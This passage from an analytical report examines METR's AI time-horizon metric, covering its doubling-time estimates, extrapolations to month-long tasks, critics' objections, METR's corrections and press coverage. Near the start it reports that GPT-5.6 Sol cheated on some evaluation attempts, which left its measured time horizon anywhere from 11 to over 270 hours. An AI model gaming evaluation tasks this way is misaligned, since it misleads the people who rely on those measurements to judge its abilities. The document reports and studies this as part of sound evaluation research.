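| 90% | 152 hours | 540 hours |

METR has only about 30 tasks of eight hours or more, so it can't reliably tell an 80 percent success rate from a 90 percent one, even though that difference changes the time horizon by a factor of 2.5 or more.

The most extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which it cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. With a slope of 0.6, they would mean success rates of about 42, 78 and 92 percent on 16-hour tasks.

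There is no obviously right way to count attempts in which a model cheats. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. If METR ignored them, the remaining attempts might not be representative, since a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard. The choice would matter much less for a model in the middle of METR's scale, where tasks of many other lengths help determine the curve. METR's results page still had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol on 2 September.

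Marcus disputes that models have outgrown METR's tasks. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph, Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, and even more at 95 percent, he said, models still have plenty of room to improve on the existing tasks. He also thinks that tasks lasting a day or two favor AI, because an engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

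He is right that the suite can still reveal failures. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was only about 70 minutes, and METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But that figure can't replace the missing long tasks, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% time horizon.

### Why METR didn't just add longer tasks

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called the solution easy. It said METR had the money to add more long tasks, especially ones of 16 hours to five days, and asked why METR had not done so.

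METR has few long tasks partly because human baselines for them are expensive. Getting four successful human attempts at each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work. At the $50 to $100 an hour METR paid its baseliners, this would cost $240,000 to $480,000 before bonuses and failed attempts. METR spent a little over $150,000 on all its baselining for TH1.

LawrenceC replied that long tasks are hard to make for other reasons too. METR had worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which a model rebuilds an existing program. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. But LawrenceC said MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite, and that models had partly mastered it during development.

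A commenter asked Kwa and other METR staff how hard it is to design new tasks. The reply was that METR had already spent several researcher-years collecting an incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and that the difficulty should grow exponentially as tasks get longer, while the results become less useful. According to the reply, most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained, and how much AI speeds people up matters more for its effects on the world than its time horizon does. The reply's last point was that at some point the metric would no longer be worth maintaining in its original form.

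The same reply listed several alternatives that researchers were working on. AI models could estimate how long tasks take people, and if the estimates were accurate enough, human attempts would no longer be needed. Researchers could also find cheaper ways to time people, or study data from ordinary work. Many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours. For example, METR might be able to tell whether next year's models make researchers ten times as productive, but not whether their time horizon is over 200 hours.

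METR has published notes on some of these ideas. In one from February 2026, it used 5,305 records of its staff's work with Claude Code to estimate the largest plausible gain in productivity. In others, it looked for signs that AI has sped up discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms, or examined who contributed the improvements in a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

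### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger set of evaluations on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on skills that could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

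In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, but METR described those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The new tasks address two of the critics' complaints, the shortage of long tasks and the narrow choice of subjects. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks but said much more work was needed. Scoring is also a problem again, because software can't determine whether an evaluation is useful. METR has to rely on its staff's judgment, which is slower and harder to repeat. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks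 to remain hard to establish.

Longer tasks may not be comparable with the old ones either. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between human time and difficulty could change again for tasks that take days or weeks. They recommend that anyone who adds longer tasks to a suite publish charts of how difficulty for AI rises with human time, so readers can check whether that relationship has changed.

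## Doubling times and extrapolation

METR's researchers are more confident in their estimate of how fast time horizons grow than in their estimate of any single model's time horizon. People who forecast AI progress rely on that growth rate, but METR's estimate of it varies by more than a factor of two depending on which years it covers.

### How METR fits the trend

METR fits the trend to the models that had the longest time horizon when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each one's time horizon against its release date and finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. With logarithms to base 2, the line is

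log₂ h = a + d/D,

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date in days from some starting point, a is the height of the line at that point, and D is the doubling time. Adding D days to the date adds 1 to log₂ h, which doubles h.

METR refits the trend line to each of its resampled data sets to get a confidence interval for the doubling time. Errors that all the models share move the whole line up or down without changing its slope much, so the doubling time estimate is fairly precise. Kwa and colleagues put its margin of error at about 19 percent, compared with a factor of two for a typical model's time horizon.

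*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) separately calculated a doubling time of 6.8 months, or about 207 days, from METR's 80% time horizons. That figure fell to 196 days once METR added models from later in 2025.

When METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, it compared the trends on the old and new tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
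|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. The yearly factor is about 7 for a doubling time of 131 days and about 17 for 89 days. METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected its regularization mistake, which had inflated recent models' time horizons the most. The true doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are therefore probably slightly longer.

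### Why the new tasks changed only the recent trend

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. For the trend since 2019, it combined their old time horizons with the new estimates for later models. Retesting would hardly have changed the three models' horizons, because the new tasks all came from HCAST, where the oldest models fail almost every task.

The change of tasks makes almost no difference to the doubling time between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 with a time horizon of about two seconds. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, 2,475 days later, with a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 on the new ones. That is 13.1 doublings on the old tasks, or one every 189 days, and 13.2 on the new ones, or one every 187 days.

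The doubling time between the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 172 days to 151 on the new tasks. GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 while Claude Opus 4.5's rose, which increased the number of doublings between them from 5.7 to 6.5. METR's own figures differ somewhat because its trend line also takes account of the models in between.

GPT-4 is at the beginning of the trend since 2023, so a lower estimate of its time horizon makes that line steeper. It is near the middle of the trend since 2019, where a lower estimate mostly worsens the fit to a straight line. METR found a slightly worse fit.

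### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The choice of years affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On TH1.1 alone, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 89.

METR saw signs of faster growth in time horizons before it published its first result. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, its researchers found that time horizons had doubled about every six months since 2023, but about every three months among models from 2024. They added SWAA partly because trends over such short periods were too unreliable to extrapolate. In the published paper, Kwa and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 was significantly above the long-run trend, but say there were too few recent models to tell whether growth had sped up.

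Later evidence suggests that AI progress had sped up, at least in some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused on these fields, where a program can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speed-up.

Part of the speed-up in METR's data may come from measuring task difficulty by how long humans take. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. The best models' time horizons passed through most of that range during 2024, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced several doublings. This effect can't explain the growth in 2025, when time horizons rose from about one hour to five.

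Researchers who use METR's trend have to choose which period to measure it over. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research, uses the 131-day doubling time because it better represents the years in which people have used leading AI systems for research. A 196-day doubling time would lower the model's growth rate by a third.

### From 12 hours to a working month

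Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often need about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful. An AI that can do month-long tasks might be able to learn a job in the same way.

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching this point was mid-2029. Their paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but the discussion section puts the upper end at mid-2030. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they expected a date around 2027. These ranges account for noise in the data but not for the trend changing or failing to apply to real work, which they consider larger sources of uncertainty.

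The same calculation can start from Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time needed for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 745 days | Early 2028 |
| 131 days | 498 days | Mid-2027 |
| 89 days | 338 days | Early 2027 |

This calculation is not a forecast, because it simply assumes that growth continues at a constant rate from a single, very uncertain estimate. Barry excluded the public tasks, corrected for noise, and calculated that the model's time horizon was 5 hours and 20 minutes. If that figure is right, each date would be three to eight months later.

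### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

METR mainly answers doubts about its estimates of how long tasks take people by arguing that an error in the level of the time horizon matters much less than an error in its growth rate. Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements are off by a factor of 10, in under a decade AI agents should be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

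If every task's true length is c times its recorded length, every time horizon changes by the same factor, and the line becomes

log₂ h = log₂ c + a + d/D.

Scaling all the task lengths by the same factor moves the trend line up or down but doesn't change the doubling time. If the lengths are all ten times too long, AI needs about 3.3 (log₂ 10) extra doublings to reach any given time horizon. That delays the date by about 21 months at 196 days per doubling, or 10 months at 89 days.

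Witkin replies that METR's errors probably vary by task, because he expects experts to save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the true task lengths are closer together than the recorded ones, and AI has progressed more slowly than METR's trend implies.

One way to represent this is to make the true length equal to c times the recorded length raised to a power k, with k less than 1. The line is then

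log₂ h = log₂ c + k(a + d/D).

The slope is now k/D, so the doubling time is D/k. With k = 0.8, for example, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 164 days. Witkin is therefore right that METR's defense holds only if the errors don't depend on task length.

Kwa argues in his note for METR that even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR has the shortest tasks right but lists the longest at four times their true length, the true span is 11.3 doublings, and a doubling time of 196 days rises to about 231.

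His argument is weaker for the recent trend. On TH1.1, the time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is only six doublings. If the same fourfold error built up over this range, it would remove two of those doublings and raise the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to about 134. This is why Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham worries that errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

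It isn't clear whether the error makes the trend look too fast or too slow. Barry's analysis suggests that METR overestimates how long most of its longest tasks take, which supports Witkin. But results from SWE-bench Verified suggest that using experts' times would shorten the doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to that benchmark, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

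METR thinks the human times may explain the difference. SWE-bench's times are estimates of how long an engineer who knows the code would take, and METR's check of six issues suggested that this knowledge saves proportionally more time on short tasks than on long ones. Witkin expects the opposite, though six issues are too few to settle the question.

ErnestScribbler also tested how errors in the human times affect the trend, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled baseliners. If it did, METR's time estimates for long tasks are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR reports.

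### The trend on private tasks

Contamination could also affect the trend, because newer models may have trained on test tasks that didn't exist when older models were trained. abstractapplic tried to rule this out by repeating METR's analysis with only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private. This moved the projected date for reaching month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 using only the trend since GPT-4o.

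Kinniment found the 2039 date surprising and said that if the results were that sensitive to whether tasks were private, METR would have to rethink its tasks and analysis. But she suspected that the date came from the removal of SWAA, which abstractapplic had excluded by keeping only HCAST tasks and which she also counted as private. Without SWAA, models from before 2023 have no time horizon, so the trend covers about two years instead of six.

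abstractapplic put the SWAA tasks back and also corrected the length of a month, from 730 hours of clock time to 167 hours of work. The date moved to mid-2030, or mid-2029 for the trend since GPT-4o. By abstractapplic's account, these dates were half a year and two years later than the ones from the full set of tasks.

Kwa explained that the original result was so unreliable because it used fewer tasks and a shorter time span. Only 32 of METR's 170 tasks were fully private HCAST tasks, which should widen the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. Using a third of the time span also triples the error in the slope, for a total factor of 6.9.

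Kwa then ran the analysis himself with the private tasks, SWAA and RE-Bench. He got a doubling time of roughly eight months and a similar date to the original paper's, but with much wider error bars. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, METR's program would not run because the fitted trend sometimes sloped downwards, which would mean newer models had shorter time horizons. When he forced it to continue, the 80 percent interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. He agreed it is doubtful that the time horizon works as a measure at all with so few tasks.

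The corrected result gives no sign that contamination created the trend. But the error bars are too wide to rule out a moderate effect, and abstractapplic warns that METR can't be sure its private tasks never leaked.

### Other growth curves

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it fits the data well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. They had only 12 leading AI models, so they thought a curve with more parameters would probably fit random variation in the data and make worse predictions.

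They also point out that some other curves look almost the same as an exponential at first. One possibility is that the logarithm of the time horizon itself grows exponentially:

log h = a + b·e^(ct).

When ct is small, e^(ct) is close to 1 + ct, so the curve is almost a straight line. Another possibility is an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off at some maximum A:

h = A/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

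Long before its midpoint m, a logistic curve with ceiling A and growth rate r is nearly equal to A·e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. METR's data showed no sign of leveling off, so no one could tell from them when a plateau might come.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests four curves on the TH1.1 data, using a statistical model that estimates AI ability and task difficulty together. Ability grows at a constant rate in one, which is equivalent to METR's exponential trend. In another, it follows a quadratic curve and speeds up. A power-law curve can speed up or slow down, and the last curve levels off. All four fit about equally well, but they lead to different dates:

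| Curve | Time horizon of one month (95% interval) | Time horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
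| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give average dates within 10 months of each other for reaching a one-month time horizon, but two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. Moss thinks the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

These dates aren't directly comparable with the ones for a working month, because Moss probably counted a month as 730 hours rather than 167. Moss's exponential curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months. Working backwards from September 2028 at that rate gives a time horizon in February 2026 of about 5 hours if a month is 730 hours, but only about one hour if it is 167. Using 730 hours makes the exponential date about nine months later than it would be for a working month.

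Kwa replied that METR has data from 2019 onwards, and that most of the alternatives probably wouldn't fit those earlier years. He guessed that an exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fit about equally well, though all of them fit poorly around a bend in the trend shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's choice of an exponential is reasonable because it is the simplest curve that fits, but the data don't show that growth will stay exponential.

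### What could change the growth rate

Kwa and colleagues give several reasons the trend might change. Companies have trained models to carry out long series of actions, which may explain the faster growth since 2024. That faster growth could continue, or it could be a one-time gain. Computing power may also become harder to increase. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so if computing power grows more slowly, time horizons could too, by a large amount.

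*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about TH1.1, predicts for this kind of reason that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, as companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. Once that training takes up a large share of a company's computing power, the company can no longer expand it so quickly. The essay acknowledges that AI could speed up research enough to prevent the slowdown.

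Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up the trend. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

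This is evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on a general index of AI capabilities rather than on time horizons, and it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

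### Kwa's caution about very long time horizons

Time horizons must also grow faster than exponentially at some point if anyone builds an AI that can do every task a human expert can, however long, with at least 50% success. Such an AI would have an infinite 50% time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

Kwa and colleagues point out that an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for studying explosive growth, because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence do not.

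In his note for METR, Kwa accepts that growth will probably speed up eventually but warns that small assumptions about how it does so have huge effects on forecasts. His example is a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Changing only the parameter that controls how growth departs from an exponential can move the forecast arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over coding work, from 2028 to 2050. Kwa says there is little data on what that parameter's value should be.

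A simpler model shows why the data can't settle this. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days, and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 131/(1 − 0.9), or 1,310 days, so the time horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years. With a 5 percent reduction, that takes more than seven years. Yet the 3.8 doublings from 12 hours to a working month take 432 days with the 10 percent reduction and 464 with the 5 percent reduction, a difference of about a month.

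Kwa also doubts that anyone knows what a time horizon of months or years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long jobs involve working with other people. An AI with a three-year time horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or it might do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which the AI and a person exchange messages over several turns, so its results can't show which.

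### How the 2025 trend has fared

In March 2025, METR announced that time horizons had been doubling every seven months. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out in February and had a time horizon of about one hour. On that trend, the best model a year later, after 1.7 more doublings, would have had a time horizon of about 3 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which the seven-month trend would not have reached until March 2027.

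The gap could be smaller than it looks, because the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 5 hours. But even Barry's estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes is about five months ahead of the trend. Extrapolating with the three-month doubling time that METR had seen among 2024 models would have given 16 hours, much closer to the measured figure.

Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the paper's important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the prediction of month-long tasks by 2030, and that he thought the paper did well on both. The long-run doubling time has barely changed, but time horizons grew faster than it predicted in the year after the paper was published.

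TH1.1 can't show whether the faster growth continued after that. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days would imply time horizons of about 31, 51 and 100 hours by November 2026, all well above the 16 hours up to which METR can measure reliably.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of the METR trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research outside METR's tests. His main evidence is OpenAI's data about its own work. He says that the length of task OpenAI's agents could do at 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

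OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these figures into rough time horizons if the tasks in each row are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 15 minutes, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its seven-month doubling trend. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

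With only two groups of tasks, these estimates are very uncertain, especially at 80 percent success. They support Naam's point that AI does much worse on real research than on METR's tasks, where the best model had already reached at least 16 hours. They also fit his claim of slow growth at 80 percent, but growth at 50 percent is close to METR's trends.

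## What METR changed in its published figures

Since March 2025, METR has changed its time-horizon chart, the chart's title and the text around it. Most people who quote the time horizons see these, but have probably never read the notes and forum threads in which METR's researchers answer critics.

*METR* (West 2025), a forum post that reproduces the text of the original announcement, presented the result as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". The trend was for tasks that agents complete with 50 percent reliability. The word "software" appeared only in the last sentence of the summary, in a forecast.

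As of 2 September 2026, METR's results page showed both the 50% and 80% time horizons, with an explanation near the top that they came from software tasks. The page also had a warning about measurements above 16 hours, eleven questions with answers, and a dated list of updates.

It is hard to trace most of these changes to a particular critic:

| Date | Change | Reason METR gave |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 January 2026 | "Software" in the paper's title | None in the paper's abstract |
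| 22 January 2026 | Kwa's note on the metric's limitations | Criticisms and misreadings of the paper |
| 29 January 2026 | TH1.1 and new estimates for 14 models | Models were outgrowing the old tasks |
| 6 February 2026 | Results page | None on the page |
| 3 March 2026 | Lower time horizons for recent models | A mistake in METR's own calculation |
| 8 May 2026 | Notice about measurements above 16 hours | Limits of the current tasks |

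### The title and the forecast

METR posted *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* online on 18 March 2025 and revised it on 30 March. The online version still had that title in mid-December. Kwa and colleagues added "Software" to the title in the version for NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and later changed the online title to match.

Critics had asked for this kind of precision since the beginning. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, accepted that the paper made no claim about tasks in general, but complained that posts on social media did. None of the posts he had seen mentioned that a graph about software might not apply to other kinds of thinking. The new title addresses that complaint, but the complaint may not have prompted the change. Conference reviewers could have asked for it, or the researchers could have decided on it themselves.

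The forecast in the announcement also exists in two versions. In the forum post, and on METR's website in December 2025, METR predicted that AI agents would do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks "in under a decade". The copy on METR's Substack has "under five years". The paper uses the longer period. It isn't clear when or why METR changed the wording.

### What the results page adds

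The first question on METR's results page is whether "time horizon" means how long AI agents can act on their own, and the answer begins with "No". METR rejects two other common misreadings in the same way. Other answers cover the success rate, the human completion times and the shape of the trend. METR names no critics there, but it clearly wrote several of the answers for people who had misread the chart.

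Much of this was already in the 2025 paper, including the warnings that the tasks were tidy and that the baseliners lacked context. The main difference is that the warnings now appear next to the chart instead of in a long technical document.

The page isn't entirely consistent, however. METR defines task length as the time a human expert needs, and says only further down that a new hire or freelancer is a better comparison. Someone who reads only the definition will get the impression Witkin objects to.

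The 80% time horizon has also become more prominent. Kwa calls it an afterthought in the original work, but METR now shows it in the same graph as the 50% horizon. This suits critics such as Marcus, who consider 50% too low a bar, though METR explains on the page only why it doesn't go as high as 99%. Witkin thinks people risk reading too much into the 80% figures as well, because the tasks are so unrealistic.

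Readers can now check more of the work. An interactive chart shows each TH1.1 task as a point, colored by how often a given model succeeded, with the fitted curve drawn through the points. METR also links to its code and raw data. Outsiders had already reworked some of its data in 2025, and Nguyen and Fithian have since recalculated the time horizons of 26 AI models on all 228 TH1.1 tasks. Some information is still missing, including the data needed to test whether more skilled baseliners got the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR for.

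The update log is less useful as a history of the metric. It has 17 entries, 14 of which only record new models. It does not include the release of TH1.1, although readers can switch between the old and new versions of the results. Some of the early dates are also puzzling. METR lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as added on 4 April 2025, but it was the leading model in the announcement two weeks earlier.

METR also warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a result only once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. In September, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published result, so a gap at the end of the chart doesn't mean progress has stopped.

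### The correction and the 16-hour notice

In its log entry for 3 March 2026, METR says it corrected "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". METR doesn't state in the entry how large the error was or who noticed it.

The largest practical effect was on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added on 20 February. On 17 March, Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that METR had announced a time horizon of more than 14 hours for Anthropic's latest model. Thompson described the February announcement accurately but gave readers the old figure, which METR had lowered to about 12 hours two weeks earlier.

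The 16-hour notice, by contrast, formalized a warning that METR's staff had been giving for months. Kwa wrote in January that the suite lacked tasks long enough for future models. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, that it would have to design longer tasks to keep using the method. Lee reports that after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's David Rein wrote on X, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

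Cotra (2026), who works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she doesn't take this uncertain figure literally, but she still concludes that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

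METR's November 2026 update may also reflect outside advice. In October, Nguyen and Fithian recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help show whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. Six weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix called "Time Horizon Diagnostics", though METR could have planned it earlier. Naam, who strongly criticizes how people extrapolate METR's chart, credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and real work, and cites the November update as part of its effort to improve.

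### What happened to each objection

The table groups the main objections by what METR did about them, whether or not the objection was the reason:

| Outcome | Objection or problem | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the numbers | Too few long tasks | Released TH1.1 with 17 more tasks of eight hours or longer |
| Changed the numbers | A mistake in the code made the curves too flat | Lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% |
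| Changed the wording or warnings | The tasks are mostly software | Changed the paper's title and explained the limit on the results page |
| Changed the wording or warnings | The baseliners were new to their tasks | Told readers to think of a new hire or freelancer |
| Changed the wording or warnings | A 50 percent success rate is too low | Put the 80% time horizon in the main graph |
| Changed the wording or warnings | Estimates for the best models are too imprecise | Marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable |
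| Separate study, headline unchanged | The trend may apply only to software | Estimated time horizons in other domains |
| Separate study, headline unchanged | Code that passes tests may not be usable | Asked researchers and maintainers to review it |
| Separate study, headline unchanged | Models may have trained on public tasks | Recalculated the results without those tasks |
| Accepted but not adopted | A more flexible curve would fit better | Kwa agrees, but METR still described its two-parameter curve in September 2026 |
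| Accepted but not adopted | Failed baselines say something about task length | Kwa agrees that using them would lengthen the tasks, but METR still leaves them out |
| Disputed | The exponential trend comes from the choice of curve | Kinniment found a similar trend with straight lines |
| Disputed | Errors in the human times invalidate the trend | Kwa thinks they would hardly change the doubling time |
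| Disputed | The 80% time horizons are about ten times too long | Kwa and Barry disagree with the analysis |

METR accepts some changes that it hasn't made. One of these, counting failed baselines, would raise the time horizons, so the changes would not necessarily make AI look less capable. Counting them would also make new figures harder to compare with old ones.

METR's check on public tasks may not fully answer Witkin. He notes that METR says about 34 percent of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He also identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Barry counted only 18 percent of the HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public, so his private-only results may include tasks whose solutions are online.

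### Who speaks for METR

METR's researchers usually answer critics as individuals. Kwa's January note for METR is the closest thing to a general rebuttal, and he wrote it in the first person. He says the paper has attracted "various criticisms" but doesn't name the critics. Kwa, Kinniment, Barry and LawrenceC have also replied in the comments under critical posts. Kinniment said in one reply that she wasn't speaking for METR.

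These replies are often detailed and frank, and some persuaded the critic or led to a correction. But it can be hard to tell what METR itself believes. For example, someone who reads only METR's results page would not learn that Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve.

Witkin's essay was a more public challenge. METR did not comment before *Transformer*, an AI news publication, ran it. Witkin acknowledges that METR reviewed many of its own limitations and that some of its researchers discussed them at length in comments, but he has little sympathy because METR had publicized the result much more confidently. He calls the wording of its original thread on X "misleading science communication" and thinks the summary on its website was barely better.

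Kwa published his note in the same month that Witkin's critique circulated. He covers the baseliners' skill and the failed attempts, but not their hourly pay or METR's recruiting through its staff's contacts. METR says on its results page that it asks people to finish as quickly as possible, which is relevant to Witkin's complaint about pay, but it doesn't describe the payments there.

One reader of the essay suggested that if Witkin expects other baseliners with different incentives to be faster, he could predict by how much and take the prediction to METR or another group willing to repeat the measurements. The reader thought this would be more useful than arguing about whether the chart can "be saved", because the chart clearly contains some information and the disagreement is over how much.

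### The chart in the press

On 5 February 2026, the day before METR's results page went live, MIT Technology Review called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI" in an article. Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. METR recommended the article in its progress report as "particularly nuanced".

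Thompson also spoke to METR's staff for his essay. The first myth he addresses is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. He suggests that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme, because people attach meanings to it that its creators never intended.

By April, the chart mattered well beyond AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), originally published in the New York Times, describes investors studying the chart for signs of a slowdown and AI companies competing for longer time horizons. The reporter considers it only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. The article explains that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

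Even so, the same article contains two of the errors that METR has tried to prevent. It describes the time horizon as the length of task an agent can complete "reliably", although the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length. It also reports that METR's second experiment with developers found a probable speedup of about 20 percent, even though METR had warned that the data were unreliable.

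Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the reporter she wasn't sure how long the trend would last. Chris Painter, its president, said 2026 was the first year in which it felt as if AI research and development might be fully automated within the year. Members of the research team gave estimates from less than 1 percent to around 10 percent for the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, would begin in 2026. These are personal judgments, not results from the chart, but a newspaper reader sees both together.

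Mistakes about the basic result have also continued. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage of the November update, wrote that the original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months, but the figure METR announced in March 2025 was seven months.
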